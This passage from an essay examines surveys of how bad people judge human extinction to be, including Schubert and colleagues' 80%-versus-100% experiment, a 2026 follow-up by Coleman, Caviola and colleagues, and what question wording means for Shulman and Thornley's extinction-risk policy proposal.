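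The answers can be converted roughly into the weight w, the number of times worse extinction is than the deaths of everyone alive. If those deaths count as a loss of 1, survivors recover and each death counts equally, the first step in the experiment is a loss of 0.8 and the second is a further loss of w − 0.8. The second is greater only if w is above 1.6. On the superforecasters' medians, AI ranks above nuclear weapons only if w is above about 2.1. If their answers are taken literally, the 77% of British participants who did not find extinction uniquely bad would therefore rank nuclear weapons first. Hardly any of them can have had such a formula in mind, and some may have doubted that the survivors would recover.

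### Later evidence and its limits

The American and Oxford samples were replications within the original study. Both gave the same overall pattern, except that the sterility version had no statistically significant effect in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues received funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which have an interest in the subject, but they preregistered the two large experiments and published their data.

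The closest later study is *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). It is not an independent replication, because it did not repeat the comparison of 80% with 100% and Caviola also worked on the 2019 research. In its American and Chinese samples, between 66% and 70% thought extinction within a century would be bad, compared with 78% in the earlier research. When Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

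Low probability estimates don't explain that rank. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought the chance would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely it would have to be that everyone in a city of a million people would die for preventing those deaths to be the top priority. Answering this question first lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but the participants gave extinction no higher priority relative to other issues. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change participants' priorities either.

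Here too, the answers depended heavily on the question. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, and the median respondent wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on it. That is far more than Shulman and Thornley propose, which suggests that voters might tolerate their package, though the sixth-place ranking suggests they might also drop it quickly if it competed with hospitals for money.

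Surveys like these can't show whether extinction is uniquely bad. Parfit could still be right even if most people overlook future generations. If most people agree with him after reading about a wonderful future, their agreement depends on assumptions that the experimenters supplied. The participants couldn't know whether survivors would recover or whether the future would be good. None of these experiments compared AI with nuclear war.

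Public attitudes matter for a policy that claims to follow citizens' preferences. Shulman and Thornley cite the rise from 23% to 50% and 77% as a reason to think longtermists could persuade more people to pay for things like refuges. But a government that wanted to add this concern to its cost-benefit analysis would have to choose the wording of the question, which would determine much of the answer. It would also need to ask how much people would pay, since someone can find extinction uniquely bad and still refuse to give $5 a year to prevent it.
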